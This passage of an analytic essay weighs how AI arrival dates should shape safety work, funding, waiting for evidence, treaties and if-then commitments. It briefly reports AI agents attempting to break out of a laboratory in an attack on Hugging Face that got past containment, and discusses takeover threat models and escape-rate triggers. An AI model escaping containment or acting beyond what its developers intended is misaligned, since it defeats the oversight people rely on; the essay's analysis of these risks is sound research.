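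The last argument is that people who prepare for AI arriving in 2029 can still prepare for 2040 if they turn out to be wrong, whereas people who prepare only for 2040 get no second chance if it arrives in 2029. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind similarly argues that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they could put in place at short notice, because AI could arrive before the end of the decade. But the argument doesn't work for tasks that can't be put off. Forethought gives the example of building a community of safety researchers in China, which would be most useful if AI arrives late but would probably take a long time.

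### Why late dates might have more leverage

If superintelligence arrives late, the resources for preparing for it have time to grow. Much of the money and many of the people in AI safety have come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Forethought puts the movement's historical growth at 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the movement would have two to six times the resources it had in 2027. It would probably also know better how to use those resources, since researchers have analysed some of the threats in depth only in the last few years, such as a small group using AI to carry out a coup.

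Growth can reverse the result of the 2015 formula. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that safety work attracts more safety work, so that a 1% increase in the total today keeps the total 1% higher permanently. Under his assumption about difficulty, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether people need the answer in 2030 or 2060. The amount of work already done on each problem therefore matters, rather than the future neglect of the early scenario, because one more unit is a larger percentage of a small total. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work, so the value of work on the early scenario relative to the later one is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable.

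He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. How much an early date adds to the value of work done now depends mainly on whether that work replaces what others would do later or leads them to do more. A technical fix that any competent team would find by 2032 is useful only if AI arrives before then. A course that trains twenty researchers, however, has most of its effect after they graduate.

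His colleagues' individual guesses ranged from 0.17 to 1.7 for the relative likelihood of the soon scenario, from 0.5 to 3 for the relative relevance of the work, and from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, which would make later-focused work eight times as valuable as early-focused work. Multiplying the highest gives 153, in favour of early-focused work. Probably nobody gave all the lowest or all the highest guesses, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion.

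Funders face a similar problem when they decide how fast to spend. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a calculator that searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success, given the probability of AI arriving in each year. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, compared with 3% at most in practice. If safety was hard, the best rate was about 35% when AI was likely to arrive around 2030 and about 5% when the median date was 2050. The chance of success in their model follows an S-shaped curve, so small amounts of preparation achieve little, and a funder with enough time can do better by saving until it can pay for enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve.

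*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the recommended rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AI is expected very soon. The paper also states that this model is not correct.

It is also easy to underestimate the risk that saved money will be lost before it can be spent. In work published on 24 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as one of the organisations with a crucial role in paying for AI safety. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

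### A two-year master's degree

Trevor Levin applied the calculation to a career decision in a 2026 article for *Multiplier*, a newsletter from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. His hypothetical reader can take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make this person 40% more effective in each later year through 2036, and their effectiveness would otherwise stay constant.

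Treating a median forecast of late 2033 as a deadline makes the job and the degree equally valuable. The job allows seven years of work before AI arrives, and the degree allows five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is equivalent to seven. When Levin uses a distribution of arrival dates instead, the degree is slightly more valuable.

He then argues that people should care less about when the technology arrives than about when the most important decisions about it will be made. Some of these decisions have probably been made already, and others will come well after the technical milestone. He uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who puts 15% of the importance of those decisions before 2029 and 40% after 2036. On these figures the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The degree misses everything before 2029 but still scores higher,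 at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

In the last step, Levin adjusts for leverage by multiplying the importance of the period before 2029 by 3 and that of the period after 2036 by ⅓. Levin gives the earlier period more weight mainly because early scenarios are more neglected and easier to plan for.

| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
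| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | ⅓ | 13.3 | 13% |

The job now scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, and the degree still scores 63. Levin compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

Levin does not test how much his conclusion depends on the multiplier of 3, but his other numbers are enough to calculate it. If *a* is the multiplier for the period before 2029, the job scores 15*a* + 45 and the degree scores 63, so they are equal when *a* = 1.2. The job is therefore the better choice for a reader who thinks early work has even 25% more leverage than later work, and Levin could have halved his multiplier without changing his advice. The threshold is this low because the degree was ahead by only 63 to 60 before he introduced leverage.

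The advice is more sensitive to Levin's other assumptions. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the reader's effectiveness to break even, which may be realistic for someone who can't get a good policy job without it. Levin also assumes that a beginner achieves as much in 2027 as in 2035. If the reader would achieve less than 40% as much in the first two years as later, the degree is the better choice even with his multiplier, because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, the break-even multiplier. If the benefit of the degree continued after 2036, the break-even multiplier would rise to about 1.6, with the late period still counted at a third.

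Levin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they may well be "totally wrong". He doesn't advise everyone against a master's degree, and he suspects that the safety field's current division of effort may be close to what his weights imply.

### What the future would be worth

Preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows it, which the calculations above leave out. MacAskill and Taylor at Forethought therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future if no takeover happens. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research, namely the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. (The middle date is the last year of what Cotton-Barratt called "soon" in 2015.)

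For each date, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them together. The table lists Taylor's guess first and MacAskill's second. Each row assumes that the world has avoided takeover and succeeded in all the rows above.

| Chance that the world | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
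| avoids other global catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| gives power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| avoids later failures to reflect or to bargain | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On Taylor's figures, the future is 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario (0.27 ÷ 0.21). On MacAskill's, it is 54% more valuable (0.068 ÷ 0.044). A team that could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario for the early date to offer more leverage. These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is. If the team thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, they double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

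MacAskill and Taylor think that a sudden, early arrival of superintelligence would make it easier for a few people to seize power and give institutions less time to respond. They also see a drawback to a late arrival, which is that China is more likely to be in the lead. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and thinks that if it did, the chance of extreme concentration of power would be about 50%. Readers who disagree with these estimates about China will reach a different conclusion for 2045.

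Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less after an early arrival. Yet in the table's row for that risk, 2035 is only 5% better than 2027 by Taylor's estimates and 8% better by MacAskill's. Most of the difference between the two dates comes from the two rows on values and reflection, partly because they include less extreme concentrations of power. These rows are also the hardest to find evidence for, and the notes beside the table describe some of the numbers as "illegible guesses". The 2045 column also seems to contain an error, since Taylor's four probabilities multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 given. Correcting it would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

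The two of them warn that they could easily have reached the opposite ranking if they had used a slightly different model or made the estimates on a different day. They had first expected the future to be most valuable if AI arrived late. They consider the idea of including the value of the future more important than their numbers.

Their advice depends on a person's role. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range, because they may well reduce risk by 30% to 50% more there. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, and a slower transition might let them pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research.

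MacAskill and Taylor tentatively advise a third group to plan for ten years or more. This group wants to improve the future that follows if humans stay in control, for example by preventing coups that use AI. Its work is wasted if AI takes over, which MacAskill and Taylor think is less likely if AI arrives late. The belief that an early arrival is more dangerous therefore gives this group a reason to focus on late dates, although it gives people who work against takeover a reason to focus on early ones.

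### Slow projects and fast ones

Ord thinks that governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI, though he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against it to betting on it. He writes in *Broad Timelines* that he used to believe there wasn't enough time left for him to write another book, because a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

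Ord acknowledges that this figure accounts for probability but not leverage. Suppose his alternative to the book is a series of short papers with an immediate effect, and that work counts for three times as much if AI arrives within five years. The papers are then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 times their ordinary value, and the book is worth 0.8 times its own. The book must be at least 1.75 times as good as the papers to be the better choice, compared with 1.25 times if leverage is the same at every date. Ord writes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, and guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would remain the best about half the time. Levin's degree is the worse choice under a similar multiplier because it offers an improvement of only 40%.

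In reply, Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He considers the early scenarios more neglected, easier to plan for and riskier, and expects people to think more practically about a danger that is close. He also thinks these scenarios are fairly likely, giving about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. He expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI arrives late, and thinks work aimed at later dates is less likely to be useful if AI arrives early.

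If Greenblatt is right about the last point, it could matter even to people who find an early arrival unlikely. For example, a plan for 2029 might keep 70% of its value if AI arrives in 2040, while a plan for 2040 might keep only 20% if AI arrives in 2029. With a 25% chance of the early date, the plan for 2029 has an expected value of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.775, and the plan for 2040 has an expected value of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.80. The two are so close that a small advantage in leverage would put the early plan ahead. However, Greenblatt does not measure how well such work transfers.

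He also expects early-focused work to do little harm if AI arrives late. Another reader disputed this, pointing to companies such as Anthropic that give an early date as a reason to advance the frontier of AI. If that speeds up a technology that would otherwise have arrived late, the plan has negative leverage in the late scenarios, and the harm has to be subtracted from the sum. Ord mentions less dramatic harms, such as compromising one's values to please the people currently in charge of companies and governments.

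Greenblatt sympathises most with the objection that a large share of the work should go into improving the future after AI takeover has been avoided, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He currently accepts neither claim, but says he is very uncertain. His position is fairly close to that of MacAskill and Taylor, who also advise people who can work directly on takeover risk to focus on early dates.

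### Which inputs are guesses

The sum can expose some errors even without precise inputs. It shows that a 20% chance of being too late is not enough to rule out a book, nor is the low probability of an early date enough to rule out preparing for it. It can also show which disagreements matter. Levin's reader, for example, doesn't need to know whether the early multiplier is 2 or 3. Cotton-Barratt concluded from his models only that neither scenario was better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one would therefore often beat an ordinary opportunity in the other.

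Researchers could better measure some of the inputs, such as neglectedness, which depends on how people in the field divide their time between early and late scenarios. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that they were neglecting the early ones, partly because nobody wants to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste afterwards. Ord now suspects that they are neglecting the late ones, but says he doesn't know the full range of work under way. If most of the field followed Greenblatt's advice, the early scenarios would become less neglected and the next person would have less reason to follow it.

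Every estimate of leverage depends on how much protection a year of safety research provides, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes this the central unknown in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. A short delay improves safety a lot if safety research is productive, but only a little if it is not. Similarly, someone might choose to work on an early scenario because hardly anyone else does, but that work has little value if two years of research cannot make the systems safer.

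## Whether action can wait for better evidence

A government that does not know how close superintelligence is, or how much a year of safety research would help, could wait until it knows more. People who say that humanity must act now usually have three reasons. They expect no clear warning, think any warning would leave too little time to prepare, and believe that acting needlessly would do much less harm than acting too late.

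Whether action can wait depends on when warning signs will appear and how long countermeasures take, so a short timeline alone does not settle the question. Suppose that AI capable of taking over the world is five years away, that AI systems will misbehave in obvious but harmless ways for the last two of those years, and that countermeasures take six months. There is then time to wait for the misbehaviour before acting. If such AI is thirty years away and countermeasures take twenty-eight, action can wait two years at most.

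### What waiting is worth

In their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why an irreversible decision needs a stronger case than a reversible one. In their example, a planner must decide whether to develop a natural area without knowing how much people will later value it. If she waits, she can still develop the land later, but once she has built on it, she can't restore it. If she expects to learn more in the meantime, she has an extra reason to wait, because developing now would give up the chance to use what she learns. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

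The same reasoning can favour delaying a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs 15 and prevents a loss of 100 that threatens with probability 0.2. Taking it now costs 15, and never taking it costs 20 on average, so acting now looks right. But there is also the choice of waiting until the truth is known. If the threat turns out to be false, which has a chance of 80%, waiting has cost nothing. If it is real, there may still be time to pay the 15, but the window may also have closed, with probability q, and then the whole 100 is lost. On average, waiting costs

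0.2 × [(1 − q) × 15 + q × 100] = 3 + 17q

Suppose a threat has a probability of 0.2 and would cause a loss of 100 units, which a precaution using 15 units would prevent if taken in time. Waiting will show whether the threat is real, but if it is, there is a probability q that the precaution will then be too late. The expected loss from waiting is 3 + 17q, which is less than 15 unless q exceeds about 0.71. Even someone who thinks waiting will more likely than not leave them too late should therefore wait if q is below that threshold, because the precaution would probably be wasted. If the threat has a probability of 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 7.5 + 42.5q, and acting now is better once q exceeds about 0.18.

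Both results assume that waiting reveals the truth and that spent money can't be recovered. Changing those assumptions can matter as much as changing the probability of the threat.

| Situation | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.2, waiting reveals the truth | 15 | 3 + 17q | 0.71 |
| Probability 0.2, the evidence misses half of real threats | 15 | 11.5 + 8.5q | 0.41 |
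| Probability 0.5, waiting reveals the truth | 15 | 7.5 + 42.5q | 0.18 |
| Probability 0.2, waiting reveals the truth, 12 of the 15 refunded if the threat is false | 5.4 | 3 + 17q | 0.14 |
| Probability 0.2, waiting reveals nothing | 15 | 15 + 5q | never |

If waiting reveals nothing, the person faces the same choice later with less time, so there is no reason to put it off. If the precaution is mostly refundable, a 15% chance of being too late justifies taking it now. An early arrival date raises q, but it does not show how much people will learn or whether they can get their money back. The three reasons for acting now concern these other numbers as well as q. "No clear warning" means waiting teaches little, "preparation takes too long" means q is high, and "acting needlessly is cheap" means 15 is small compared with 100.

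### Whether a warning will come

The best-known case that no clear warning will come is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each participant had behaved as people do alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

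Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so each tries to appear calm while checking how the others react. In his view, a fire alarm works mainly because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false. He predicts that nothing will act as a fire alarm before AGI arrives. He expects warning signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

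Yudkowsky supports this with two historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran the first one three years later. If the inventors could not see these breakthroughs coming, people who knew less had little chance. But Yudkowsky chose them because the inventors were surprised, so the examples do not show how often that happens. He concedes that people also said "fifty years" when a technology really was fifty years away, and concludes that the forecast feels the same to the person making it in both cases.

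His evidence about AI researchers is more direct. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He also cites a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but expected it to take 121 years to reach the same chance that machines could take over every *occupation*. He takes the gap as a sign that they had no real model of progress. A reader of the essay suggested a more charitable explanation. The people asked about occupations had first estimated when several individual jobs would be automated, and may have felt obliged to give a much later date for the last occupation.

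The essay's most useful contribution is a test for anyone who says it is too early to act. If astronomers saw an alien fleet due to land in thirty years, a serious government that chose to do nothing today would have a schedule of what it would start and how many years before the landing. Someone with no schedule is probably just procrastinating. Yudkowsky noticed the same habit in people who planned to donate to MIRI "next year" and were often still planning to a year later. He asks people who intend to work on alignment later to spend only a couple of hours every six months writing down and publishing the best plan they can think of. His argument about warnings supports starting work like this early, but it does not by itself justify precautions that require major sacrifices.

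Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms and about how people come to take a risk seriously. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. In a fire at a Woolworths shop in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace argues that concern normally grows as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons all became respectable worries without a single decisive moment.

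One of Grace's readers replied that this is a poor record to rely on. The reader argued that the world lacked a way to make dangers common knowledge, and so handled COVID-19 badly and did not prevent the Chernobyl meltdown. Grace admits that gradual persuasion isn't obviously adequate for AI. Her disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore more about whether people can act before an alarm than about whether they react too slowly.

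Events in 2026 partly tested both views. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which people widely accept as a sign that AGI is near, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. OpenAI's agents did almost exactly that in the July attack on Hugging Face. Two months later, Amodei cited the attack as a central example when he called for a slowdown, so it influenced people who could change what AI companies do.

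The attack did not produce agreement. Trump rejected a slowdown, and some sceptics still deny that there is any risk of superintelligence. People who accept the facts can also draw opposite conclusions from them. The agents did something their developers had not intended, which suggests that control is already failing, but the minimal economic damage suggests that companies can still discover such failures while they do little harm. Amodei also cited AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason for alarm, so it is hard to say how much the attack alone changed his mind.

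This fits Grace's account of accumulating evidence better than Yudkowsky's picture of people sitting silently in the smoke. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep publishing articles that called fear of extinction foolish, but several now publish warnings instead. He was right, though, that the evidence would remain open to dispute. He also allowed that worry might become more acceptable shortly before the end, so these warnings do not show that plenty of time is left.

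### Drastic measures before the evidence is clear

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose drastic early measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society only as fast as organisations adopt it, which will take decades, as the switch from steam to electricity did in factories. Companies and regulators would therefore have time to see problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control an AI system by limiting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down, as well as by getting its goals right.

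If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, waiting will produce useful evidence and the chance to act will disappear only slowly. They add that some precautions would do harm. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure, where one breach or bad decision could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattack. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. In the example above, that means paying for better evidence so that more can be learned by waiting.

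Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified what would count against their view. In late 2025, they and several people who wrote *AI 2027* published a list of shared conclusions in the magazine Asterisk. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The Hugging Face attack is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because it got past ordinary containment of the kind they rely on. But people found out about the attack and could respond, as they would expect.

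Much of this dispute is about whether people can recover from a failure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compare the optimists with the pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about causes and effects. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance. Guests on one podcast may not be typical, but waiting for more evidence has more value if the dispute is about causes, which evidence can settle, than if it is about values. If Yampolskiy is right, however, the decisive evidence could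 come only from the catastrophe, when it would be too late to act.

MIRI's technical governance team agrees with Yampolskiy and has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would set limits based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model.

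| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | the coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |

These are strict limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. Because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute, the treaty would also restrict some research. To make cheating difficult, it would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored buildings.

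Scher and colleagues do not claim that governments are ready to sign this treaty, and they admit that it would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They urge haste because verification will get harder. Today a frontier project needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can find them. If suitable chips spread widely, or AI research speeds itself up, a treaty that would work now might be impossible to enforce later. This is a reason to think q is high even if superintelligence is decades away.

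That does not mean every part of the proposal has to start at once. Governments could track new chips and locate existing ones without banning any training, and they could negotiate a text to have ready in a crisis. Those steps would keep a halt possible while imposing a small fraction of its burden, and Scher and colleagues themselves describe a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. The case for an immediate ban also depends on the claim that training is so close to disaster that a halt would come too late if governments waited for more evidence. Scher and colleagues answer that a 10% chance of extinction is already unacceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to base policy on it.

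### The people who die while others wait

If superintelligence would cure disease, delaying it would also mean that some people die who could have been saved. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to raise worry about the technology, now makes this argument against long delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view.

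Bostrom considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. A higher average does not make the gamble attractive. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once.

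In a second model, he lets safety research reduce the risk over time and asks how long to wait. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the logarithm is negative, the model recommends launching at once. The table applies his formula to two starting risks.

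| Fall in risk per year | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

Under the model, the best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the danger too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, about 2.5% of the population each year. In the second row, the best choice under the model is to go ahead with a 19% chance of killing everyone, because one more year would reduce that chance by less than the share of people who would die during it.

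Bostrom then adds that people may care less about the distant future, may be averse to risk, or may expect life after superintelligence to be much better. These changes move the date but don't usually produce a very long delay. More importantly, he separates the time before AGI exists from the time between building it and deploying it. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study, so a pause of months or a few years is most valuable at that point. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under some assumptions, it is even best to speed up development to reach that pause sooner.

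How long to wait depends heavily on whose losses count. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the background risk of other catastrophes that could end humanity. In that model, it is best to keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than that year's background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, the risk from AI starts at 20%, and safety work removes a tenth of it annually. Under Binder's rule, the best wait is then about 29 years, until the risk is below 1%. Bostrom's formula gives eight months with the same starting risk and rate of progress, because it counts ordinary deaths as the harm of waiting and gives no weight to people not yet born. In 2003 he had argued the opposite, that even very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future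 generations if they reduce existential risk.

A critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong called its calculation close to irrelevant to policy because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote its surgery metaphor as general support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it may be part of a reasonable view and is worth examining separately. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, also considers his own survival, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

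Bostrom says his paper does not support any particular policy, and he lists ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one, much as false alarms might. Work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes, and better chips could accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, but they mean that a mistaken precaution can do harm well beyond its direct expense.

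### Deciding in advance what evidence would be enough

Someone can believe the stakes are high without demanding drastic action today. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, took this position in *Call to vigilance* (2021), the last essay in his series on why this could be the most important century. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. But he thought it was often unclear which actions would help and which would do harm, so he asked readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He advised them to take steps that look good under many assumptions, and otherwise to learn, build relevant careers and prepare to act when the time comes.

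This differs from the habit of saying "later" that Yudkowsky criticises, provided that people use the time to prepare. It is also easier to defend when there is plenty of time. Skills that take ten years to acquire looked more useful in 2021, when Karnofsky estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI within almost forty years, than they do to someone who now expects it by 2030. People can also be vigilant without having decided what signs to watch for.

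In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, Karnofsky describes how a company or government can commit to a particular response if a particular capability appears. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must have safeguards that stop users from getting that help, and must delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. People who disagree about timelines can accept the same commitment because it imposes little burden if the capability never appears.

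Bostrom's most elaborate model supports the same idea. It starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and assumes that a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk. The best plan in this model is a rule for when to launch and when to keep working, rather than a fixed launch date. Passing one test would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, leaving aside any improvement in the system, because very dangerous systems rarely pass. The tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since such systems pass 90% and 80% of the time.

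A useful trigger specifies who measures what, which result counts, and what must happen by when. For example, a laboratory independent of the developer might run each new model 200 times in a sealed network. If the model escaped without being told to in more than two of those runs, the developer would have to suspend training that uses internet-connected tools within 24 hours, and could not resume until another laboratory had repeated the test successfully. A model that never escapes in 200 runs could still have an escape rate of about 1.5%, or about 15 escapes among a thousand agents.

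The trigger must also come early enough for the response to work. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, and that safeguards take a year to build. If people started building only when AI reached 160 hours, the safeguards would be ready a year after it became dangerous. Kokotajlo estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate it would double three times in a year, so the trigger has to be at 20 hours. If it doubles every three months instead, the trigger has to be at 10 hours.

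A promise to take "appropriate measures" if a model poses "serious risk" doesn't specify what would trigger action or what the developer would then do. The developer can always decide that the risk is not yet serious, and people outside the company can't show that it has broken its word. Yudkowsky worries that people will disagree about whether a warning sign is real, as they might about whether smoke means fire, and a vague trigger invites the same disagreement. A precise threshold that everyone knows in advance could partly serve as the fire alarm he describes, because nobody would need to persuade the others that it was time to act. Bostrom thinks that, in theory, allowing deployment only once a system meets safety standards is better than an outright ban, but he doubts that regulators could specify sensible standards precisely enough.

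A precise promise does not help if the people who made it can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Some revisions are reasonable, such as replacing a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. A company could make such revisions without being free to escape the commitment if an outside body had to approve each change, or if changes were delayed long enough that the old rule still applied to the model it was about to release. A law would bind the company more firmly, but legislators can also change the law.

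Proposals to stop AI development have a similar problem, because they must specify what evidence would allow development to resume. The statement against superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 asks for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, along with strong public support. It does not specify how many scientists must agree or what evidence they would need. A government could therefore declare the condition met within a year or keep the ban for ever, depending on whether it wanted development to resume.

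## How imminence becomes a case for one project

Someone who has decided to act early still has to decide how much else to give up. Many people who expect superintelligence soon conclude that nearly all of their money, working life or national effort should go into a single cause, and sometimes into a single project. Their reasons differ, and the expected date alone doesn't support any of them. Some think superintelligence will solve the other problems, so those can wait. Others think that so much depends on it that no other problem compares, or that only one large, unified effort could finish in time.

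### Leaving other problems to superintelligence

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, used to describe its mission as solving intelligence, then using that to solve everything else. This needn't mean neglecting other problems in the meantime, but Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came close to that conclusion in 2024. Asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep to its climate goals, he said it would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that he also expected AI's energy needs to far exceed any savings.

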